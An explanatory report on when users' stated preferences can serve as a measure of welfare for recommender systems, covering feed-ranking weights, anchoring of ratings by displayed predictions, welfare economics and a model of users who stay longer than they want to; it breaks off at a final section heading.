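# When stated preferences are a valid welfare target for recommender systems

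## What it means to use preferences as a measure of users' welfare

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show a particular person from far more than anyone could look through. Social networks use recommenders to order posts, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and shops to suggest products. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recommenders from search engines by the lack of a query. The user often asks for nothing in particular, so the system has to base its choices on something other than a request.

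Early recommender systems worked from other people's opinions. Tapestry, a document filter that the Xerox PARC laboratory presented in 1992, let readers record their reactions to documents so that others could filter by them. The name "recommender systems" dates from 1997, when Paul Resnick and Hal Varian introduced a special section of the journal *Communications of the ACM*. 4TU.Ethics' *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (2026), which tells this history, argues that the name makes the technology sound like friendly advice and draws attention away from its influence on what people come to prefer. Seeing a recommender as an adviser also suggests a justification for it, that a good adviser gives people what they want and people who get what they want are better off. Whether a recommender gives users what they want depends on what its builders accept as evidence of those wants.

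### How a recommender ranks items

Teaching slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) describe every feed as following the same procedure. The system gathers candidate items, predicts what the user would do with each one, combines those predictions into a score and sorts the items by score.

X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed along with a description of each step. The system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. It adds posts by strangers, which it finds by comparing a numerical summary of the user's history with numerical summaries of posts. It drops duplicates, old posts and anything from an account the user has blocked. A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, block its author, report it and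 so on, for about fifteen actions in the release of May 2026. The score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the company has given that action. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The posts with the highest scores go to the top, after adjustments such as lower scores for repeated posts by one author.

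*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added the weights it actually uses to its published code on 13 August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of that code, lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report.

Suppose a friend's holiday photograph and a stranger's angry claim about an election are both candidates for the top of a user's feed. The model predicts that the user will like the photograph and argue with the claim. The probabilities below are invented, and a like always has a weight of 0.5.

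| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Angry claim | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

X's reply weight of 5 ranks the angry claim well above the photograph, but any reply weight below 1.6 would put the photograph first. If the model also gave the angry claim a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report from this user, the report weight of −234 would lower its score from 0.32 to about 0.09, below the photograph's.

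Both columns use the same predictions about the same user and differ only in a number that someone at the company chose. A model could predict perfectly what a person will do without determining which of those actions should count in a post's favour.

The weights reflect more than values, though. JOPR points out that they also compensate for how rare an action is, and that they multiply one viewer's predicted probability of taking it, so a single report does not cancel 468 likes. The weights also change over time. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* tracked the weight on a "not interested" tap from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in late 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, on the formula that Twitter released in 2023, had already noted that platforms often adjust such weights. Users' welfare presumably did not change whenever the weights did, although the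 company's estimate of it may have.

### Stated preference, revealed preference and engagement

A stated preference is what a person says they want or value, in a rating, a survey answer or an instruction. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chose or did. Economists trace the idea to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, shares, watch time and session length. Watch time becomes a revealed preference only when someone interprets it as showing what the viewer wanted.

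Real systems mix stated preferences with engagement. X's formula includes both the predicted probability that a user will tap "not interested", which is a statement, and the predicted probability that the user will linger on the post. Likes are a borderline case because they do express something, but people also like a cousin's post to be polite. This report counts them as engagement.

Stated preferences and preferences inferred from behaviour are both imperfect evidence of welfare. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the phrasing of a question can affect the answer. They also note that reading preferences directly from choices assumes people calculate more thoroughly than they do. They report that companies have widely dropped systems that include users' ratings because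 those systems were worse at predicting what users do. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict behaviour, but stated preferences can serve other aims.

### Three uses of a stated preference

One way to use stated preferences is as data for prediction. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026), for example, studies natural language as a way to represent what users like, not just as a stopgap for new users with no history. Stated preferences used this way are valuable only to the extent that they make predictions more accurate. If someone writes that they love documentaries but never watches one, a well-trained model will learn to discount the statement, and for the purpose of prediction it should.

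A stated preference can also be an instruction. For example, before X scores any posts, it removes those containing words that the user has muted. The test is whether X complies, not whether the user is better off without those posts, because a company can have reason to comply simply out of respect for people's right to decide such things for themselves. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform may, or even must, thwart a person's expressed wish to see dieting videos if it can infer that the person has an eating disorder and research shows that such videos are bad for people with eating disorders. The question is hard only because following the person's instruction out of respect for their right to decide can conflict with serving their welfare.

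The remaining use of preferences is as a welfare target, a quantity that engineers design a recommender to increase because they believe it measures how well off users are. For example, a platform might ask users each evening whether their time there was well spent, and train its ranking to get more of them to answer yes. The company would then be assuming that users are better off when more of them answer yes. If that assumption is wrong, making the ranking better at producing yes answers will increase the error.

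This report asks only when stated preferences are a valid welfare target. The request "Show me less politics" might predict a person's clicks poorly and still be a clear instruction, but neither fact would settle whether the person's life goes better with less politics in it.

### Why economists infer welfare from choice

A preference-based welfare target rests on the preference-satisfaction view of welfare, which holds that people are better off to the extent that they get what they prefer. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2022) says this is still the dominant welfare criterion in economics, citing cost-benefit analysis and "nudging", the policy of steering choices without forbidding any. Its defenders have given utilitarian and libertarian reasons for it, and have also praised it as neutral because economists who use it don't have to decide what is good for other people.

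The preference-satisfaction view is also practical, because pleasure is hard to observe and people disagree about which things are good in themselves, whereas preferences can be inferred from what people choose. If Anna regularly buys tea when coffee costs the same, an economist infers that she prefers tea. On the preference-satisfaction view, she is then better off with tea. This conclusion takes two inferences, from choice to preference and from preference to welfare, and it is easy to make both at once without noticing.

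Beck explains that traditional welfare economics uses preferences to measure welfare only if they are complete, transitive, stable, and independent of irrelevant features of the context. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive if someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk. Behavioural economists have spent decades finding preferences that lack these properties. In an experiment by Read and Van Leeuwen (1998), which Beck cites, workers chose between an apple and a chocolate bar to receive a week later. Their choice depended on whether they were asked early or late in the afternoon, so we cannot tell from their choices alone which snack would have been better for them.

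More behavioral data would not necessarily help. According to Franklin and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer cannot infer both an agent's preferences and its degree of rationality from its behavior without adding normative assumptions. For example, someone who watches short videos until two in the morning might prefer videos to sleep and be acting efficiently on that preference, or might want to sleep but keep failing to stop. The viewing record fits both explanations equally well.

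Many behavioural economists have responded by correcting preferences instead of giving up on them. Beck calls this "preference purification" and discusses the philosopher Daniel Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health but occasionally binges on sugar and regrets it straight afterwards. Hausman thinks it uncontroversial that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that such corrections assume there is a rational agent inside the person whose true preferences are distorted by ordinary psychology, and that no plausible psychological theory supports this assumption. Beck replies that purified preferences are those the woman would have if her attitudes were coherent by standards she herself accepts, and that this requires no inner agent. Other economists and philosophers have proposed welfare measures that do not assume one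 stable preference.

The example matters for recommenders whoever is right about inner agents. The woman's regret and her general concern for her health mark the binge as a mistake, but a click log records only the binge. Learning about her regret and concern would normally require asking her, which is a large part of the case for taking stated preferences seriously.

Hausman and McPherson (2009) offer a more modest version of the view, in which preferences are evidence of welfare and not what welfare consists of. The quality of that evidence can vary by subject. People may judge well whether they enjoyed a film but badly whether a year of nightly scrolling has done them good. On this version, the validity of stated preferences has to be judged case by case.

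### Khosrowi and Beck on the missing foundation

Recommender research adopted these economic assumptions, mostly without discussing them. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi observe in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* that the field's traditional task, "finding good items", comes close to revealed preference and neglects where preferences come from, how malleable they are and how much they depend on context. A few researchers state their assumptions, which lets others dispute them. In *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, for example, Heymann, Vasile and Rohde model online shoppers as rational decision makers with limited information, and combine the interests of shopper and retailer into one welfare metric.

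Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that most of the field takes no position this definite. Recommender researchers usually say that their systems estimate users' preferences and use the estimates to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this description also offers a welfare-consequentialist justification, which judges a system by its outcomes and ranks outcomes by how well off people are, as measured by preference satisfaction. Once researchers accept this account, accurate prediction starts to look like evidence that a system benefits people.

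A justification of this kind requires an account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Khosrowi and Beck find that the field has no coherent account, so most of the research also lacks an explicit theory of which preferences bear on welfare. They say researchers instead appeal vaguely to old economic ideas that decades of work in the behavioural sciences and philosophy have contradicted. They therefore doubt whether recommenders use genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences at all, and they propose an interdisciplinary research programme to supply the missing foundation.

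"The user prefers this kind of video" may mean that the user tends to finish such videos, enjoys them, or judges them a good way to spend an evening. A test of predictive accuracy supports the claim about finishing, but justifying preferences as a measure of welfare requires something closer to the claim about judgement. Because the word "preference" covers both, evidence for the first claim can be mistaken for evidence for the second.

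*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) gives an example from outside social media. Two people who visit the same restaurants and parks may differ a lot in how they weigh the trip against the pleasure of arriving. A system that groups people by behaviour treats them as alike, even though the one who hates travelling has to endure the journey however good the evening is.

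Self-fulfilling prediction, a topic Khosrowi and Beck list for their paper, further weakens viewing logs as evidence of what users prefer. A system predicts that a user will watch cookery videos, so it fills the screen with them. The user watches one because there is little else to watch, and the log matches the prediction. The log would be the same if the user had no particular interest in cookery.

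Some philosophers think the preference-satisfaction view is stronger than its critics allow. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends versions of the view based on informed preferences against several objections, including the one about inner rational agents and the objection that reconstructing the required preferences isn't feasible. Even if this defence succeeds completely, it justifies inferring welfare only from informed preferences, and a half-second tap on a thumbnail rarely expresses one. Survey answers are more likely to do so, at least when people know the subject they are asked about.

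It seems that a measure can work before anyone has a theory of what it measures. People made good use of thermometers long before physicists understood heat. So Khosrowi and Beck's argument does not by itself show that any particular measure of users' welfare is bad. But early thermometer makers could compare their instruments with one another and test them in boiling water. A welfare target for a recommender also needs checks that could show it to be wrong.

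### Six conditions for a valid welfare target

The list below is this text's own summary of assumptions found in the literature.

1. Stability over time: asked again next week, with nothing relevant having changed, the person would give the same answer.
2. Procedure invariance: two equivalent ways of asking for the preference give the same answer. The condition fails if people construct the preference while answering instead of retrieving it from memory.
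3. Independence from the recommender: the system did not itself produce the preference that it then gets credit for satisfying.
4. Authority: satisfying the preference is good for the person who has it. Ignorance, compulsion and later regret are all reasons for doubt.
5. Fair measurement: errors in measuring preferences do not leave one group of users systematically worse served than another.
6. Scope: effects on people other than the user count somewhere, either in the measure or next to it.

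Engagement has to meet the same conditions if a company wants to use it as a welfare target. A click can depend on where the item appeared on the screen, much as a rating can depend on the wording of the question.

Measuring everyone's preferences with equal accuracy is not enough to make the measurement fair. Haupt (2025) analyses a market with a majority and a minority in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, where the recommender observes both groups' tastes only through noise. When the noise is symmetric, recommendations become more concentrated than with full information, and consumers' welfare becomes more unequal.

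For example, suppose that 800 of 1,000 users want pop and 200 want jazz, and that the system's signal is right 70 per cent of the time for both groups. The system will label 380 people as jazz lovers, of whom 140 want jazz and 240 want pop, so pop is the better guess even for someone with the jazz label. A recommender that maximises the number of satisfied users will therefore play pop to everybody. All 800 pop lovers get what they want and none of the jazz lovers do, even though the signal was equally accurate for both groups.

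A measure that is accurate for every user could still miss costs that fall outside users' welfare. Milano and colleagues mention shoppers who prefer cheap products and care little about packaging or shipping distance, and a wildlife reserve that suffers because a recommender keeps sending walkers along a nearby route. Asking the shoppers or the walkers how satisfied they are will not reveal these costs.

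Most failures of these conditions are matters of degree, and researchers often report their size in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely a group's scores spread around their average. Suppose people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 5 and 9. A change that raises the average by 0.2 points then has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 54 per cent of it. An effect of half a standard deviation would move that person above 69 per cent, and a full one above 84 per cent. Standard deviations let researchers compare studies that used different scales, but the size of an effect in these units depends on who took part. In a group whose scores varied half as much, the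 same 0.2 points would be an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

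## Ratings that move with the number shown beside them

Film and shopping sites have often displayed a predicted rating beside an item, such as 4.5 stars, and later asked the user to rate it. Engineers compare the two ratings to judge the system's accuracy, and they train the system on the user's rating. Both uses assume that seeing the prediction does not influence the user's rating. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, tested that assumption in three laboratory experiments. The figures below come from an earlier version, published by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl in *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (2011).

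### Three experiments with altered predictions

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them also saw a supposedly personal predicted rating, which the researchers had made up, of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. People who saw the high number before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, and people who saw the low number gave it 2.78, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. A control group that saw no prediction averaged 3.22.

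The second experiment used a working recommender. For each of 197 new participants, it picked a programme they had never seen and that it predicted they would rate between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. Some participants saw the true prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw no prediction. On average, those who saw a raised number rated the programme 0.40 stars above the true prediction, and those who saw a lowered number rated it 0.12 stars below, a gap of 0.53 standard deviations. Seeing the true prediction made no difference to the average rating.

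In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then 40 more with predictions displayed. The researchers had raised or lowered 30 of those predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. Ratings moved in the same direction, roughly linearly, by 0.35 stars for each star of change. The correlation between these changes and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some participants followed the displayed number closely and others not at all.

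| What people rated | People | Gap between high and low numbers shown | Gap in average ratings | Shift per star shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sitcom episode, invented predictions | 206 | 3 stars | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Various programmes, altered predictions | 197 | 3 stars | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, altered predictions | 61 | 3 stars | 1.06 | 0.35 |

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), a later review by the same team (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues), gives 0.35 as the general figure, but that is the result for jokes. The effect for television was half to two thirds as large.

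A platform that used its average star rating as a welfare target could improve its score by adding a star to every prediction it displays. If ratings shifted as much as they did for jokes, the average would rise by about a third of a star without anyone enjoying anything more. The platform might also overestimate its accuracy. If it predicts 4 stars for a joke that a user would otherwise have given 3, and seeing the prediction raises the user's rating to 3.35, the measured error is 0.65 instead of 1.

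### Does the number matter, or the advice?

Anchoring is the psychological term for a pull towards a starting number. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates, although they knew the wheel was random. Ratings might shift in the same way, in which case even a random number would move them. But users might also treat a predicted rating as advice based on their taste.

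To separate these explanations, Adomavicius and colleagues told some of the sitcom viewers that the system was in an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. The predictions shown were still 1.5 and 4.5, but the gap in ratings fell from 0.70 stars to 0.25, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that trust matters and that the effect is not purely numerical.

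It is plausible that people discount a system they distrust, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The 2011 version does not directly test whether the two gaps differ. Its published averages and standard deviations imply that the gap shrank by 0.45 stars with a standard error of about 0.35, so chance could easily account for the change. The paper also reports the remaining effect as 0.16 standard deviations, while its averages imply about 0.27.

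Some viewers saw the prediction only after the episode had ended, just before they gave their rating, and ratings were still 0.55 stars higher after a high prediction than after a low one. These viewers had already finished the episode, so the prediction cannot have changed how much they enjoyed it, only how they rated it.

Displayed ratings also influence people when their own money is at stake, so the effect isn't just carelessness about ratings that have no consequences. The 2022 review describes experiments in which participants could buy songs at a price they named themselves, between 0 and 99 cents. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised the price they offered by almost 20 per cent, even when they had to listen to a sample first. A purchase is a revealed preference, so a platform that relied on purchases instead of ratings would still have this problem.

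### Other ways of displaying the prediction

A different display might reduce the distortion caused by showing a predicted rating. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), compared seven displays, again with jokes, and raised or lowered the true predictions by one star. None of the displays removed the bias, but its size varied. Ratings after raised and lowered predictions differed by 0.80 stars with a precise number, 0.67 with stars alone, about 0.49 with graphical bars, and 0.45 with a two-way verdict.

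The graphics themselves may not have caused the reduction, however. People in that comparison answered on a numerical scale, so the bar was not only a picture but also a mismatch with the answer format. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the display and the answer format separately. When the two matched, the gap was 0.79 stars for numbers and 0.70 for graphics. When they did not match, it was about 0.5 stars, whichever of them was graphical. For these altered predictions, only the match made a statistically significant difference. People seem to carry a displayed value over to their answer more readily when both use the same scale, though in the song experiments some of the effect remained despite a change from stars to cents.

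Much of this describes older recommender systems. Netflix replaced its stars with a "percent match" and thumbs up or down, and social media feeds generally display no prediction at all. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2021) examined ranked lists. According to the 2022 review, telling people that an item was on a list of top recommendations did not noticeably bias their ratings unless the list also displayed predicted ratings. Other users' average ratings, which many shops still display, biased people about as much as personal predictions did, and showing both had no greater effect than showing one.

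These later studies extend the 2013 result to new settings, but the same four researchers ran them, so they are not independent replications. A separate group, Cosley and colleagues, found a similar effect in 2003 when people re-rated films they remembered. According to the 2022 review, little research has looked at whether the shift lasts even a day, so it is unclear whether people's tastes change or only the ratings they give.

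### Reversals, arbitrary prices and framing

Long before anyone studied star ratings, psychologists had evidence that people often construct a preference while answering, out of whatever the question makes prominent. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value, which is the average payoff over many plays. One pair was:

- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning \$4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing \$1, worth $0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.95$ dollars on average
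- a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning \$16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing \$2, worth $0.33 \times 16 - 0.67 \times 2 = 3.94$ dollars on average

Many people chose a safe bet over a long shot when asked which they would rather play, but they often put a higher price on the long shot when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

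Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but the lowest price they would accept is \$3.50 for the safe bet and \$5 for the long shot. A person's lowest selling price is the amount of money they consider exactly as good as the bet, so these prices imply that they prefer the long shot, even though they chose the safe bet. This violates procedure invariance, because choosing and pricing are equivalent ways of asking which bet someone prefers. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar prizes, much as a numerical answer scale gives weight to a displayed number.

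This is a violation only if the two questions are equivalent. A viewer who gives a documentary five stars and then watches a sitcom rated three has not necessarily reversed a preference. The viewer may have given the five stars out of admiration and chosen the sitcom because they were tired.

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a pattern they called coherent arbitrariness, in which the level of people's prices is arbitrary but the order is coherent. They asked business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the lowest fifth offered about \$16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and students in the highest fifth about \$56. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball,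 and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one.

A social security number carries no information about keyboards, so asking for a price after mentioning 15 dollars should be equivalent to asking after mentioning 85. The prices people give differ, so procedure invariance fails. The size of the effect is uncertain, since Maniadis, Tufano and List found a much weaker one in 2014 when they repeated another of the paper's experiments.

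If ratings behave like these prices, a user's ordering of items is more reliable than the level of the ratings. The ordering may be enough for choosing what to show next, but a welfare target should show whether users are better off this year than last, and that requires reliable levels. Even the ordering is reliable only if the same influence acts on every item, and a site that displays a different prediction beside each film shifts each rating by a different amount.

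Framing effects come from wording alone. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When it was described as "400 people will die", only 22 per cent chose it, though the outcome was the same. Psychologists often call this a failure of description invariance. It is also a failure of procedure invariance in the broad sense, because two wordings of a question are two ways of asking it. A platform that asks users what share of their evening's scrolling was worthwhile might get a different picture from one that asks what share was wasted, though the two shares should add up to 100 per cent.

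### Noise that averages out and bias that does not

People's ratings also change when the display stays the same. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) had people rate the same films more than once. The root mean square error between their ratings (the square root of the average squared difference) ranged from 0.557 to 0.8156 stars. The algorithm that won that year's Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, had an error of about 0.86 on the same measure. The films and users were different, but people seem to predict their own ratings only somewhat better than a good algorithm does.

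Noise of this kind is a smaller problem for a welfare target than anchoring. Suppose that each rating $r_k$ has three parts:

$$r_k = v + b + e_k$$

Here $v$ is the rating that would reflect the user's opinion, $b$ is a systematic shift caused by how the site asks, and $e_k$ is a random error that differs each time and averages zero. The difference between two ratings contains two such errors, so its typical size is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one. The upper figure of 0.8156 therefore implies an error of about 0.58 stars in a single rating. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 ratings divides this by $\sqrt{25}$, to about 0.12 stars. Averaging does not reduce $b$, because the shift is the same in every rating. If every displayed prediction were a star too high, the average rating would overstate users' satisfaction with jokes by 0.35 stars, whether it came from ten ratings or a million.

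Noise and anchoring need different remedies. In *Rate it again* (RecSys 2009), Amatriain and colleagues proposed asking users to re-rate items to reduce noise. This would not reduce anchoring if users saw the same prediction both times. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) explores an algorithm that adjusts ratings known to be biased. A platform can do this only if it has a record of what each user saw, and a single correction for everyone would be wrong for many people, given how much the joke raters differed. Hiding the prediction until the user has rated the item seems simpler.

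Averaging ratings would also be a problem even if users answered with perfect consistency. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) point out in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that star ratings are ordinal, but recommender researchers routinely treat them as an interval scale, where equal steps mean equal amounts. If someone gives one film four stars and another three, we know they liked the first more, but not how much more. Suppose two users give film A 3 and 3, and film B 2 and 5. B wins with an average of 3.5 against 3. But if two stars means 1 on a 0 to 10 scale of enjoyment for both users, three stars means 6 and five stars means 8, then A averages 6 and B only 4.5. Each user ranks the films the same way in both calculations, so the winner depends entirely on the assumed distances between the stars. For the same reason, the direction of a shift of "0.35 stars" is more certain than how much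 it matters to anyone.

### Do preferences settle with experience?

The economist Charles Plott gave the best-known reply to these findings. In 1979 he and David Grether set out to show that preference reversals would disappear once people had real money at stake, and found that they did not. Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. On this view, people who are asked a strange question only once in an experiment have not yet learned how to answer it.

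Some evidence supports Plott. James Cox and Grether reported in 1996 that after five rounds of an auction with feedback, people's prices for bets mostly agreed with their choices. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found in 2003 that people in repeated auctions tended to move their bids towards the prices they had just seen, even when those prices contained no information about their own tastes. Repetition can therefore make answers consistent by shaping preferences as well as by revealing them. The difference matters for a recommender because much of the feedback its users get is more of what the system already predicts they like.

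The hypothesis is most plausible for things that people choose often and whose effects they feel at once, such as coffee, familiar songs or a comedy series in its fifth season. A person who has heard a song fifty times probably knows how much they like it, so a number on the screen should have little influence on their rating. None of the experiments described here tested this, since they measured reactions to unfamiliar programmes, single jokes and sampled songs. But they suggest that experiencing something once, just before rating it, is not enough to prevent that influence. Ratings also provide little of the feedback that Plott has in mind, because a user who gives a joke four stars instead of three rarely notices any consequence.

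The hypothesis is of little use for rare choices and slow effects. People choose a university course once or twice, and may need years to find out whether the news they follow has made them better informed or just more anxious. Someone asked whether a year of using an app was good for them has no year on a different feed to compare it with.

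## A model of users who stay longer than they want to

A company that distrusts ratings might ignore what people say and watch what they do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022; published in *Management Science* in 2024), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explain how this can fail even for a company that wants only to make its users happy. In their example, a party guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

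Platforms that rank by engagement are in the host's position. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave profit out of their model, so whatever goes wrong in it comes from treating behaviour as preference. Advertising, which people often blame because it gives platforms a reason to keep users scrolling, plays no part in the model.

### Two selves and four numbers

The model divides a user into two decision makers. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, if the item appeals to it, goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self looks ahead. It decides whether to open the app, but once there it can leave only after an item that did not hook the impulsive self. Four numbers describe the situation:

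- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then takes the next item automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants more. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$ and so on, for an average of $1 + q + q^2 + \dots = 1/(1-q)$ items. Each item is worth $v$ and takes time worth $W$, so this phase contributes $(v-W)/(1-q)$.

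In the second phase the reflective self has had enough. Further items are worth nothing to it but still cost $W$ each, and they keep coming until one fails to hook the impulsive self. The expected number of these extra items is $p + p^2 + \dots = p/(1-p)$. Adding the two phases gives the expected utility of a visit, $S$:

$$E[S] = \max\left(\frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p},\ 0\right)$$

The zero is there because the reflective self foresees the second phase and stays away if the visit as a whole would leave it worse off. If the user does visit, the expected session length, $T$, is:

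$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose $v = 2$ and $W = 1$. In the first five rows below, $q$ stays at 0.8 and the feed becomes more and more moreish. In the last row, the feed holds the reflective self's interest for longer and never hooks the impulsive self.

| $q$ | $p$ | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
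| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | above 5/6 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

As $p$ rises, sessions double in length, and then the user stops using the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, often among the heaviest users. They prove that when only $p$ changes, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user a utility of exactly zero.

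In the last row, sessions also average ten items, but the user gains 10 from each visit. A platform therefore cannot tell from average session length whether its users are delighted or about to quit.

Full session records would distinguish the two feeds in this example, because session lengths vary more when $q = 0.9$, but they would not always reveal a difference in utility. In the model, swapping the values of $p$ and $q$ leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. A feed with $q = 5/6$ and $p = 0.8$ has the same distribution as one with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 5/6$, but the first feed's utility is 2 and the second's is 0.

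### When longer sessions are good news

Engagement is a good guide in the model if the platform can only improve the feed in ways that raise $v$ and $q$ together. Moreish content can also be good for people, up to a point. Suppose items that hook the impulsive self are also better, so that $v = 2 + p$, with $W$ and $q$ still at 1 and 0.8. Utility then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.55, and falls to zero at about $p = 0.9$, where sessions average 14.5 items. Session length increases over the whole range, so the platform can't use it to tell when to stop raising $p$.

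Even a user with perfect self-control can have a longer but less valuable session. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need ten short videos because the platform never shows the one that explains everything. With $v = 1.2$, $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0$, the session lasts ten items and is worth 2, less than half the value of the five-item session in the first row. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if maximising engagement leaves the user worse off than the best available feed would, the chosen feed must be either more moreish than that feed or able to hold people's interest for longer with items of lower value.

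They also give conditions under which engagement is a sound target: no available content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly the same value. If $p$ never exceeds $a$, and $v$ always lies within $b$ of some value $v_0$, then the utility lost by maximising engagement is at most

$$2bT^* + \frac{a(v_0+b)}{1-a}$$

where $T^*$ is the expected session length on the feed that is best for the user. Take $v_0 = 2$, $b = 0.05$ and $T^* = 5$. If $p$ can be at most 0.1, the user loses no more than 0.73 out of about 5. If $p$ can be as high as 0.8, the limit is 8.7, which is more than the visit could be worth, so the guarantee is empty.

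A platform cannot observe $p$ or $v$ directly, so it needs another way to check whether the conditions hold. One suggestion is to ask users how long they wanted to stay. If they wanted to see five items and saw nine, the four extra items imply that $p = 0.8$. Another is to ask how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. Satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if $p$ is greater than $q$, and eventually rises if $q$ is greater.

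Using stated preferences to decide how far to trust clicks is less demanding than using them as a welfare target. The platform collects far fewer survey answers than clicks, but it needs only enough for this purpose. The answers can be biased and still show whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length, as long as the bias is the same for sessions of every length. It would not be the same if, for instance, people felt ashamed of long sessions and marked them down.

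The number of visitors is also informative, because users whose time is worth more elsewhere leave first. At $p = 0.8$ in the table, a user whose time elsewhere is worth 1.2 instead of 1 would already have quit. A platform that looks only at the sessions of remaining users would miss these departures.

Kleinberg and colleagues also use the model to predict the effects of design changes. A suggested break, for example, works like an item with low moreishness, which gives the reflective self a chance to leave. But *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that when a short-video platform promoted bedtime reminders recorded by celebrities, use rose and stayed higher, both late at night and overall. The campaign changed the ranking of only about 0.25 per cent of the videos recommended to users each day, but the study attributes the rise to the system matching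 videos to users more accurately as a result. The model treats the rest of the feed as fixed, whereas a recommender that learns from every reaction keeps changing it. The study measured only engagement, so we don't know whether the extra viewing was good for anyone.

### Is the reflective self right?

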